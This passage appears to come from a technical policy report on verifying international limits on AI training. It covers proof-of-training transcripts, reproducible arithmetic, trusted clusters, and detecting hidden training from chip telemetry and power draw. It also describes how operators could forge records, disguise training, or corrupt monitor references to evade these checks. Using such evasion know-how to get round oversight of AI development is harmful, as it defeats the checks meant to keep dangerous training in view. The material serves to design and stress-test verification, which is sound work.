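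Repeating ten segments gives a 40% chance of detecting a false record, and repeating 45 gives a 90% chance. Repeating 45 segments takes 4.5% of the original computation. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, that would take 1,000 H100s about 13 days. The operator also has to store the checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

Choosing segments at random works badly when very little of the record is false. With one false segment in 1,000, the same 45 repetitions would find it only 4.5% of the time. Jia and colleagues therefore repeat the segments with the largest changes in the weights, since honest training usually changes the weights gradually and a false segment is more likely to contain a jump. Other researchers have since published forged records that pass the original Proof-of-Learning checks. A verifier would do better to repeat some suspicious segments and some random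 ones, so that the operator can't predict which segments will be checked.

### An operator that knows the true record

Jia and colleagues require that verifying a training record take no more computation than training the model, and that forging a record take at least as much. This is enough to deter a thief, who would save no computation by forging a record instead of training a model.

An operator hiding a prohibited run has already done the training, so it knows the true transcript and can use it as a starting point for a false one. It may also be willing to spend twice the cost of the original run to avoid being caught. Shavit defined a harder problem for this case, which he called Proof-of-Training-Transcript.

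In his notation, a transcript is T = {M, D, W}, where M is the settings (including the random seed), D is the ordered batches of data, and W is the checkpoints. Wₜ is the set of weights that the operator has to explain. A protocol pairs R, the rules the operator follows when it trains and reports, with V, the verifier's test. The protocol has to meet three conditions.

- **True records pass.** Pr[V(T, Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
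- **The test is affordable.** V takes at most J time, which makes the protocol "J-efficient".
- **Forgery is expensive.** No method A that takes less than F time can turn T into a substantially different transcript for which Pr[V(A(T), Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₂. This makes the protocol "F-hard".

"Substantially different" means the data or settings differ by more than an agreed amount. For an agreement, J should be a small fraction of the cost of the run, and F should be many times that cost.

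Read literally, the last condition is too weak. If δ₂ is small, it rules out only forgeries that pass nearly every time, so it would allow a forgery that passes half the time. Choi and colleagues' definition, which covers false claims about training data, is stricter and requires the verifier to reject every computationally feasible forgery with high probability.

Shavit left it to others to find a protocol that provably meets his definition. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed how to test for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem. Another complication is that the snapshot covers only one chip's share of the weights. Shavit's intuition is that matching a false transcript to one share is probably about as hard as matching it to the whole model, but he does not prove this.

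### Committing before the run starts

The verifier can make forgery harder by requiring the operator to commit to parts of the transcript in advance. In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware logs a hash of the settings and training data before training begins. At that point, the operator doesn't know when the chip will take a snapshot or what the weights will be when it does, so it can't prepare a false record that leads to those weights.

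The verifier can also require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. It can then regenerate the starting weights and compare them with those in the training record. This stops an operator from reporting the second half of a long run as a new run.

Fine-tuning is an exception, because it legitimately starts from a trained model. Jia and colleagues therefore require a transcript for the earlier model too, and for any model before that. The chance that an honest chain of transcripts passes is the product of the chances for each one, so longer chains produce more false alarms. If each of five transcripts has a 99% chance of passing, the chain has a 95% chance.

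Choi and colleagues go a step further and derive the seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a random number the operator picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one document would give a completely different order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the operator can't feasibly have substituted another data set afterwards.

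To test the fit, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. They measure this with the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts a text:

memorisation of *d* = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on *d*

The figure is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then falls. The verifier calculates it for a sample of the data at several neighbouring checkpoints and looks for the peak. If the peak is missing or in the wrong place, the verifier repeats that segment.

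The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Using a 1% sample of the data, the test consistently distinguished honestly reported segments from those in which the operator had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated segments. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest that Choi and colleagues tried, which had a billion weights, but weaker near the end of training.

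A memorisation test can only look for data that the operator has declared. Repeating a segment of the training can expose undeclared data, because the resulting weights will differ from the recorded ones, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape both tests. This matters little for a compute threshold, since a few extra documents hardly change the number of operations, but it matters a lot for a ban on training with particular biological sequences, which a small amount of data could violate.

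Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap for compute thresholds because it makes up a growing share of training. The model generates its own data during training, so the operator can't commit to the data beforehand, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol. A verifier could still repeat segments of the training. But it would have to reproduce the text the model generated as well as the changes to the weights, and a tiny numerical difference can change a word and everything after it.

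### Why two machines disagree

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each calculation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the answer. An AI chip splits each long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently.

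*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Chips also differ in how they treat numbers extremely close to zero, and in the random numbers they produce from the same seed. Even the same chips can give different results if the operator arranges them differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions when it is split across two chips and across four. With 4-bit numbers, which developers use to make training cheaper, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed as with 16-bit numbers.

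Any tolerance wide enough for this noise also leaves room for small dishonest changes. If the two results match bit for bit, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. Researchers have tried several ways to get an exact match. An earlier method by Srivastava and colleagues calculates at higher precision and records how the original machine rounded, so that the second machine can round the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead forces every chip to add in the same order, and OPEN-1B extends Verde's software to training across many chips. Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order no longer matters. Their software checks whether the chip's ordinary fast calculation was already exact, and redoes it if it can't confirm this.

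| Work | What it ran | Cost compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights on one chip | 67% more time on an A100, 374% on an older T4 |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training a model with 1.6 billion weights on up to 48 H100s | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Training steps for models with 8 to 14 billion weights, using 4-bit numbers | 12 to 61% more time for larger inputs, 15 to 77% for smaller ones |

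This slowdown affects the entire original run, because the verifier can reproduce a run exactly only if the operator used compatible software from the start. A commercial developer would be unlikely to accept training that is five times slower. The CertiSum figures are much more acceptable, particularly since its exact 4-bit training was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training for the larger inputs.

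OPEN-1B remains the fullest demonstration. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on 400 billion tokens over about a month and published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can therefore repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check for an exact match. One machine is enough because the software works through each chip's share of the step in turn. The run took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, below even the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Rhyner and colleagues confirmed exact agreement between AMD and Nvidia chips, but over only 200 steps.

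Matching results across different manufacturers' chips would be valuable in a treaty, because each side could check the other's training on hardware it trusts. A treaty between the United States and China would need results to match on Huawei's chips too, which neither project tested.

The same work makes it possible to check inference. If an operator says that its chips spent the month answering users' questions, a verifier could run some of the logged requests through the declared model and compare the answers. On ordinary software, an answer can depend on how many other requests the server was handling. Rhyner and colleagues list systems that remove this effect but increase running time by 22% to 110%. Arun and colleagues' software, which also makes inference repeatable on different chips, increased it by 98% for a model with 8 billion weights.

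### Settling a disagreement

If the verifier repeats a segment and gets a different hash, it may accuse the operator of lying. The operator may reply that the verifier's equipment is faulty or that the verifier is lying. Arun and colleagues offer a way to resolve this dispute without a third party having to redo the work. They designed it for a customer who hires two companies to run the same job and gets two different answers.

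1. Both companies send a referee the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. They repeat the training just before that point and save checkpoints more often, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one step.
3. They send hashes of every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first that differs.
4. If the two companies agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that one operation and sees who was right.

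The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each company repeats less than 6% of the training. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest, but if both are dishonest and agree with each other, no dispute arises. The main drawback is that both companies have to do the whole job, which at least doubles the total computation, and exact arithmetic adds further overhead.

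No developer would want a rival to repeat its entire training run. Under an agreement, the verifier could repeat only segments it chooses and bring in a neutral referee when the results differ. The referee could be a small country with a few computers, which could settle a dispute between two large countries without either having to trust the other.

### Proofs that need no repetition

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a cryptographic alternative. The operator produces a short mathematical proof that it carried out a calculation correctly, and the verifier can check it without repeating the calculation or seeing the data or the weights. This would be close to ideal for training, but Arun and colleagues put the overhead of producing the proof at 10,000 times the original calculation or more. If that multiple applied directly to chip time, proving a run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy 20 million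 H100s, about as many AI chips as there are in the world, for two weeks.

Training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. Kaizen, one of the better-known systems for proving training, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. At that pace, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months to prove.

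Recent work needs less computation because it proves less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers LoRA, a restricted kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and a laptop can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. At the faster rate, ten thousand steps would take about two days. This is practical for a modest fine-tuning job, but a developer could not use it for the main training of a large model.

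*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks the finished model instead of its training. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to the test. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training lasted. The method could help enforce a rule on what a model can do, such as a maximum score on a dangerous task, provided the developer didn't train the model to hide the ability. It can't be used to enforce a compute threshold, because the proof doesn't show how many operations went into training the model.

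For large runs, the verifier still has to repeat part of the training, which requires the operator's data and weights in some form.

### The trusted cluster

Shavit proposes running the checks on a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of chips that both sides accept. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcript, and the verifier chooses which segments to test. The operator then loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports "passed" or "failed". Once the transcript has passed, the verifier can use the same cluster to check whether the training followed the rules, for instance by measuring the model's performance or sampling its training data.

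Both sides have to trust the cluster. The verifier needs to know that it calculates correctly and that the operator can't make it report a pass. The operator needs to know that nothing can leave it, so it must have no outside connection and no permanent storage. Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run the cluster, or that the two sides could guard it jointly. Any other government that relies on the result would also have to trust whoever runs or guards it. The hardware problem from chip logs also applies here, because somebody made the cluster's chips. But a thousand chips in one building are much easier to inspect and guard than millions in commercial use.

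*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about secrecy, warning that such a cluster could require new AI hardware or very strict security, and that the information inside might one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A government might refuse to put its best model in a building it only partly controls, however good the security is.

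Shavit hopes that verifiers will build up a collection of secret tests, as nuclear inspectors do, so that operators can't prepare for them. But an operator would be reckless to let an unknown program read its weights and report an answer to a rival. The verifier could reveal each test after the operator has committed to its transcript and let the operator inspect it before it runs, but that test would no longer be secret in later checks.

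The trusted cluster could be smaller if the operator did more of the work. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a segment and ask the operator to repeat it on its own chips while saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a shorter piece of that segment, and so on until the piece was short enough for the trusted cluster to repeat. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters among the tasks to finish before states could rely on this kind of verification.

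### What a true record leaves out

Suppose all of this works, and an operator with 10,000 H100s declares only one training run, which used half of them for 30 days. The verifier repeats a sample of segments, every result matches, and the run obeys the rules. In the same month, the other 5,000 chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. The transcript would pass these checks whether those chips were idle or training a prohibited model.

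Rerunning segments of the training helps an inspector account for a site's chip-hours, because it shows how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. The inspector still needs other evidence of how much the chips did in total, such as their logs or electricity use.

Shavit likewise notes that if companies voluntarily published hashed transcripts, this wouldn't prove that they hadn't also trained other models in secret. A transcript is evidence only about the run it describes, and an operator hiding a second run won't write a transcript for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore treats ruling out undeclared work as a separate task.

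## Telling training from inference by telemetry and electric current

An undeclared training run has no transcript, but its chips still draw power, heat up and exchange data. A verifier can measure these physical effects without seeing the model, code or data, and use them to judge whether a chip is training.

### Why training leaves a pattern

During inference, a model runs only a forward pass, which takes in text and computes the next token. A training step also starts with a forward pass, but then a backward pass works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator can shift this energy use but can't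 eliminate it without giving up the weight updates.

During the optimiser update, the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, so it does less arithmetic and its power draw dips briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this update helps more than anything else in recognising training.

In a large training run, thousands of chips also work in sync. Each processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results before the next step begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting power cycle, which is high during computation, lower during communication, and repeats about once a second. A large run continues this cycle for days or months. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because the serving software adds and removes requests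 at every step.

A verifier learns much less from a single reading of how hard a chip is working. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult examples of non-training work on an H100, and about 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time. Reinforcement learning makes even that harder, because much of it is generating text.

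### A classifier or a signature

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to use these patterns to check workloads. In the first, the verifier runs many examples of training and inference on its own chips and uses the labelled recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into categories. The verifier then applies the classifier to recordings from the operator's chips. The report describes this method as doubtful against a state, which might use different chips and software from the verifier's and could accept less efficient training to avoid detection.

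The second method is a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the chips' signals during that work. After the inspectors leave, the verifier compares new signals with these recordings and investigates any differences. The inspectors don't need to see sensitive conversations, because a chatbot answering questions about sport should produce much the same signals as one answering questions about cybersecurity. They would still see valuable code, so the report suggests that they might live on site for a while and have limited communication with their home country.

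A classifier tests whether a recording looks like training, while a signature check tests whether it looks like the work the operator declared. The signature check is harder to evade in principle, because hidden training would have to closely resemble the particular work declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier experiment on such a check using sensors outside the chip.

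| Study | Signal | Hardware | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine of the chip's own sensor readings, once a second | Nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight at a time | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | Classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 1,610 recordings of five seconds | Classifier |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power at the data centre's meter, 20 readings a second | None (simulation) | Simulated recordings of five minutes and of a day | Search for the training rhythm |
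| Kimpson | Current in the chip's power cables, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | Signature check |

### The chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report readings of their own condition, called telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, including power, temperature, memory use and the data entering and leaving the chip. The readings contain no part of the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. More detailed profiling tools exist, but a monitoring proposal that relies on one would make the work 13 to 54 times slower.

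Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise what the chip was doing. Their classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 simple decision trees. It first separated AI work from everything else, then training from inference.

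Across the whole collection, the classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches. It recognised 98.9% of training and mislabelled 3.1% of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of chip out of the data used to build the classifier, it still labelled undisguised work on that chip with at least 99% accuracy.

They then tested classifiers against disguises over five rounds, devising 20 families of disguise in all and retraining the classifier after each round. They measured how often the classifier detected a family that they had kept out of its training data. The average detection rate was 92%, but five of the 20 families fell below 90%. The hardest, at 43%, came from the last round, in which the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier. Once the classifier's training data included examples of a disguise, detection rose to 100%. A real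 verifier would have such examples only if it had thought of the disguise itself or had already caught somebody using it.

Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more evidence. Detection rates in these cases were at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for a rule on large training runs, although the tests used at most eight chips in one server.

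All these figures depend on readings that no one has falsified. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their method needs much the same protections as logs kept by the chip: sensor readings that the operator can't tamper with or replay, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect secure hardware to give a verifier more confidence that reports come from the chips it means to monitor.

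A cloud company can trust the telemetry from its servers because customers control their own programs but not the servers that run them. It could use this telemetry to check whether a customer who rented chips for inference is training on them.

Monfared and colleagues tried to detect whether a chip is in use without relying on trusted readings. The verifier sends the chip a new computing puzzle at a random time, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A chip that is busy with other work tends to answer more slowly. Some of the puzzles are large matrix multiplications, which make up over 90% of the arithmetic in language models. Another tests whether data is in the chip's memory. The puzzles use power and chip time. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use rather than proof. A slow answer suggests that a chip is busy, but doesn't show whether it is training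 a model or running a chatbot.

### A probe on the power cable

The verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by bringing its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that responds to changes in the magnetic field around a wire, to the power cables of one H200. They recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work (counting an idle chip as one). This gave 930 ordinary recordings, and they added 680 of disguised training.

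The random forest used 30 features of each recording, such as the share of its energy at different frequencies and how regularly it repeated. None depended on the absolute size of the current. On model families absent from its training data, it sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category.

The probe took 10 million readings a second, but slower equipment may be enough. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

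Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, again excluding each one from the classifier's teaching data when testing on it. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of them, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. A second test, which looks for the dip from the optimiser update, raised this to at least 98%. They designed that test in response to the fourth disguise, so its success is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect training under a new one.

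The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. A site with 10,000 H100s would then need 4 to 9.5 days, instead of about 3, to reach 10²⁴ operations. A government determined to break a treaty would probably accept that slowdown, though a company in a commercial race might not.

### At the data centre's meter

To put a probe on every chip at that site, inspectors would have to install 10,000 probes and prevent tampering. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier is more likely to get a meter on a rack or on the power supply to a whole building. Such a meter measures the combined power of many chips, so details within a single chip are hard to see, but the shared rhythm of a large training run should still stand out.

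The study uses simulated measurements because companies keep those from real facilities private. The simulated site runs one large, dominant job along with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The verifier has to work out whether the large job is training or inference.

The rhythm of training drifts when chips overheat, networks get congested or one slow chip holds up the rest. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training when there was no drift, but only 59% with a little drift and 23% with more. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method used to follow faint signals in sonar and gravitational-wave research.

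1. The program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly each frequency stands out from the others.
3. It considers every path that picks one frequency per frame, and gives each path a score:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

4. It reports training if the best score is above a threshold.

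A drifting rhythm still scores well because the path can follow it, while random fluctuations rarely line up into a smooth path. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day has 288 five-minute windows, so a site doing only permitted work would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows. For each one, they calculated *p*, roughly the share of training-free windows with at least as high a score, and converted it into a measure of evidence:

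*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

They multiplied these values together as the day went on and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 gives *e* = 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to trigger the alarm (5⁵ = 3,125). Unremarkable windows have values below 1, which pull the product back down. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

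Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight types of disguise at various strengths, and the method detected at least 95% of training in 43 of the 46 settings. The most effective disguise they found hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. The combined test caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, watching for longer would not have helped.

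In a small experiment on a model with 30 million weights, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Even then, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run that would normally take 10²⁴ operations in about 13 hours, so the verifier would have less than a day to catch it.

The meter detects a rhythm, and sources other than training can produce a similar one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle and inference requests arriving at fixed intervals, and their classifiers labelled at least 97% of each as training. On a real A100, the chip's own power controller produced a regular signal at around 0.4 cycles a second. A verifier could list each building's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments, but an operator who knew the list might exploit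 it.

Equipment that smooths a site's power demand could also weaken the rhythm, and operators may install it just to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips. When training is permitted, finding its rhythm doesn't show how much computation the run involves. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), covers that problem.

The detection rates are reliable only if the simulation is accurate. The training part is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real service. If real inference is more periodic than they assumed, there will be more false alarms.

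### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson went back to a single H200 with a current probe and gave the detector no examples of training. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. Recordings of this work form a two-part reference. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the first part, and the second part sets the threshold for flagging anything else.

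The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate one five-second window from the rest. An unusual window needs only a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of the windows in the second part of the reference scored below it. To avoid alarms over isolated unusual windows, the monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows, with a new window starting every second.

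With a complete reference, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows of disguised training, across five types of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a day of recordings that contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the others, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

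There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idle, and less than half an hour was token generation. No false alarms occurred during token generation, but such a short period is weak evidence about a busy service. Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

Kimpson also tested classifiers that used Gargiulo and Kulp's design and data on the new recordings. The version whose data included disguised examples detected all three runs of one kind of hidden training, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. A third classifier, fitted to data from the monitored chip, did nearly as well as the signature check. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from moving a classifier to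 different chips and workloads, which a verifier using the first method would have to do.

### Loud and silent failure

The signature check depends entirely on its reference, which Kimpson deliberately spoiled as a test. When idle time was missing from both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

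A monitor can also fail without producing false alarms that would reveal the problem. In one test, the first part of the reference data contained only token generation, while the second also contained idle time. The detector had not learned what idle time looked like, so it gave those windows high scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no alarms on token generation or idle time.

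Training in the reference data can also make the monitor miss hidden training, without raising more alarms on declared work. If it is in the first part of the data, the detector learns to treat training as normal, and if it is in the second, the threshold rises. Kimpson found that a small amount of training in the reference data could be enough.

An operator who controls the chips during the recording has a reason to let this happen, so inspectors have to witness the recording and make sure that no training is under way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code the chips are running. Nuclear disarmament experts face a similar problem when they compare warheads with a template, because they first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead.

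Kimpson recommends recording the reference over several sessions because, in a small side experiment, a reference from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same declared work when it was run on other days.

Inspectors also need to test the monitor on training runs they know about. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, and the silently failing one described above flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the failure. But a monitor with another corrupted reference passed this test, flagging more than 99% of ordinary training, and still missed a disguised run completely. The test runs therefore have to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training, even though the detector doesn't learn from them.

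### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which need not be training or a violation. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a program that ran every step of training but discarded the updates, so that no model changed. Training and non-AI work score about the same, so a higher score doesn't indicate that training is more likely.

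Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to find out what happened. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. If an agreement required operators to declare all their work, any undeclared program would break the reporting rule. Inspectors would still have to look at the code, or have part of the work repeated on a trusted cluster, to find out whether the operator had also broken the rule on training.

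A classifier's alarm is more specific, because it indicates that a chip was probably training. How probable that is depends on how common training is. Take 10,000 half-minute recordings, of which 100 contain training, and apply the rates that Rahman and Tajdari report:

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.031 ≈ 307

Only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct, despite the 98.2% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the verifier can adjust the threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a cloud company would want fewer so that it didn't accuse honest customers.

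False alarms also multiply with the number of chips. If each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They could respond only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, because a site would need about 1,000 H100s to reach 10²⁴ operations in a month. But none of the four studies tested such a rule, and a software update could also change the signals from hundreds of chips at once.

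Every important change in the declared work would require another recording session with access to the code. This is manageable for a site that runs one model for months. A cloud company with hundreds of customers, each changing its software at any time, would need inspectors on site almost all the time.

### One chip and a cooperative opponent

Kimpson's results come from one chip and one model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The experiment didn't test a probe covering several chips or a service running many models under changing demand. The reference would have to include all of that work, and nobody has measured how much recording that would take or whether hidden training would still stand out from such a varied mix.

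The margin was narrow even in these conditions. The hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from different combinations of the same recordings, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. The hidden run stayed above it each time, but by as little as 0.017.

Kimpson also chose the disguises in advance, did not adjust them to defeat the detector, and left out the type on which the two classifiers had performed worst. The perfect score on 188 episodes therefore applies to an operator who hides training but doesn't know the verifier's method or doesn't respond to it. A state would try to learn that method. When Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the details of a classifier, its detection rate on one disguise fell to 6%, and the rate recovered only after they retrained the classifier with examples.

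## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

A compute threshold limits the amount of training, which a verifier can't learn just by recognising training in a chip's power draw. Energy seems a natural measure because every operation uses some. If a verifier knew how much energy a site had used and how much the declared work had needed, the difference would put an upper bound on any other computation the chips had done.

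### Adding up the declared work

Baker and colleagues call this approach compute accounting. The verifier estimates the total work the chips did, subtracts the declared work it has already checked, and considers whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents it as a way for a developer to show that it didn't train a prohibited model in its data centres, by accounting for their full capacity. The method resembles reconciling chip-hours from company logs, but its estimate of the total comes from sensors and doesn't depend on those logs.

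The total computation depends on the chips' peak speed, number, active time and utilisation, as Avellar sets out. A verifier can look up the peak speed, count the chips, and use electricity meters to record when they are active, but utilisation is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. They propose three ways to deal with this uncertainty.

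- The verifier counts the hours that the chips were active and assumes that the operator ran its declared work as efficiently as possible. Any hours beyond the minimum are unexplained.
- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the energy used, and subtracts the operations that the declared work required.
- The verifier uses a signature check and treats as explained only the hours whose signals match the declared work.

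If a verifier assumes maximum efficiency, even an honest operator's declared work can leave a lot of chip time unaccounted for. For example, 10,000 H100s active for a whole month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A declared training run of 10²⁵ operations would use 6.9 million of those at 40% utilisation, but only 5.6 million at 50%. If the operator achieved 40% but the verifier thinks a skilled operator could have reached 50%, the verifier has to allow for 1.6 million chip-hours of other work. That is enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for payment, although this would mean giving technology to a rival.

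Recomputation also complicates estimates of operations from energy. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The verifier then has to decide whether the other 5 × 10²⁴ were repeats or a second project. An agreement could limit recomputation, but a strict limit would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so estimating operations from energy suits it better.

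Precision also depends on where the meters are. A few standard meters can measure a whole building, but the verifier then has to subtract the energy used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids the subtraction but may require changes to the design of every server. In either case, inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also check whether the site gives off about as much heat as the metered power would produce.

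### Why energy doesn't give a count

*flop around and find out llm training workload size* tests the energy method with and without attempts to defeat it. The experimenter ran 88 training configurations on two V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and calibrated an estimator on two-thirds of them. On the rest, estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network lowered it to 10.4%. When the experimenter altered the workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The same person designed the estimator and tried to defeat it, so a determined state might mislead it more.

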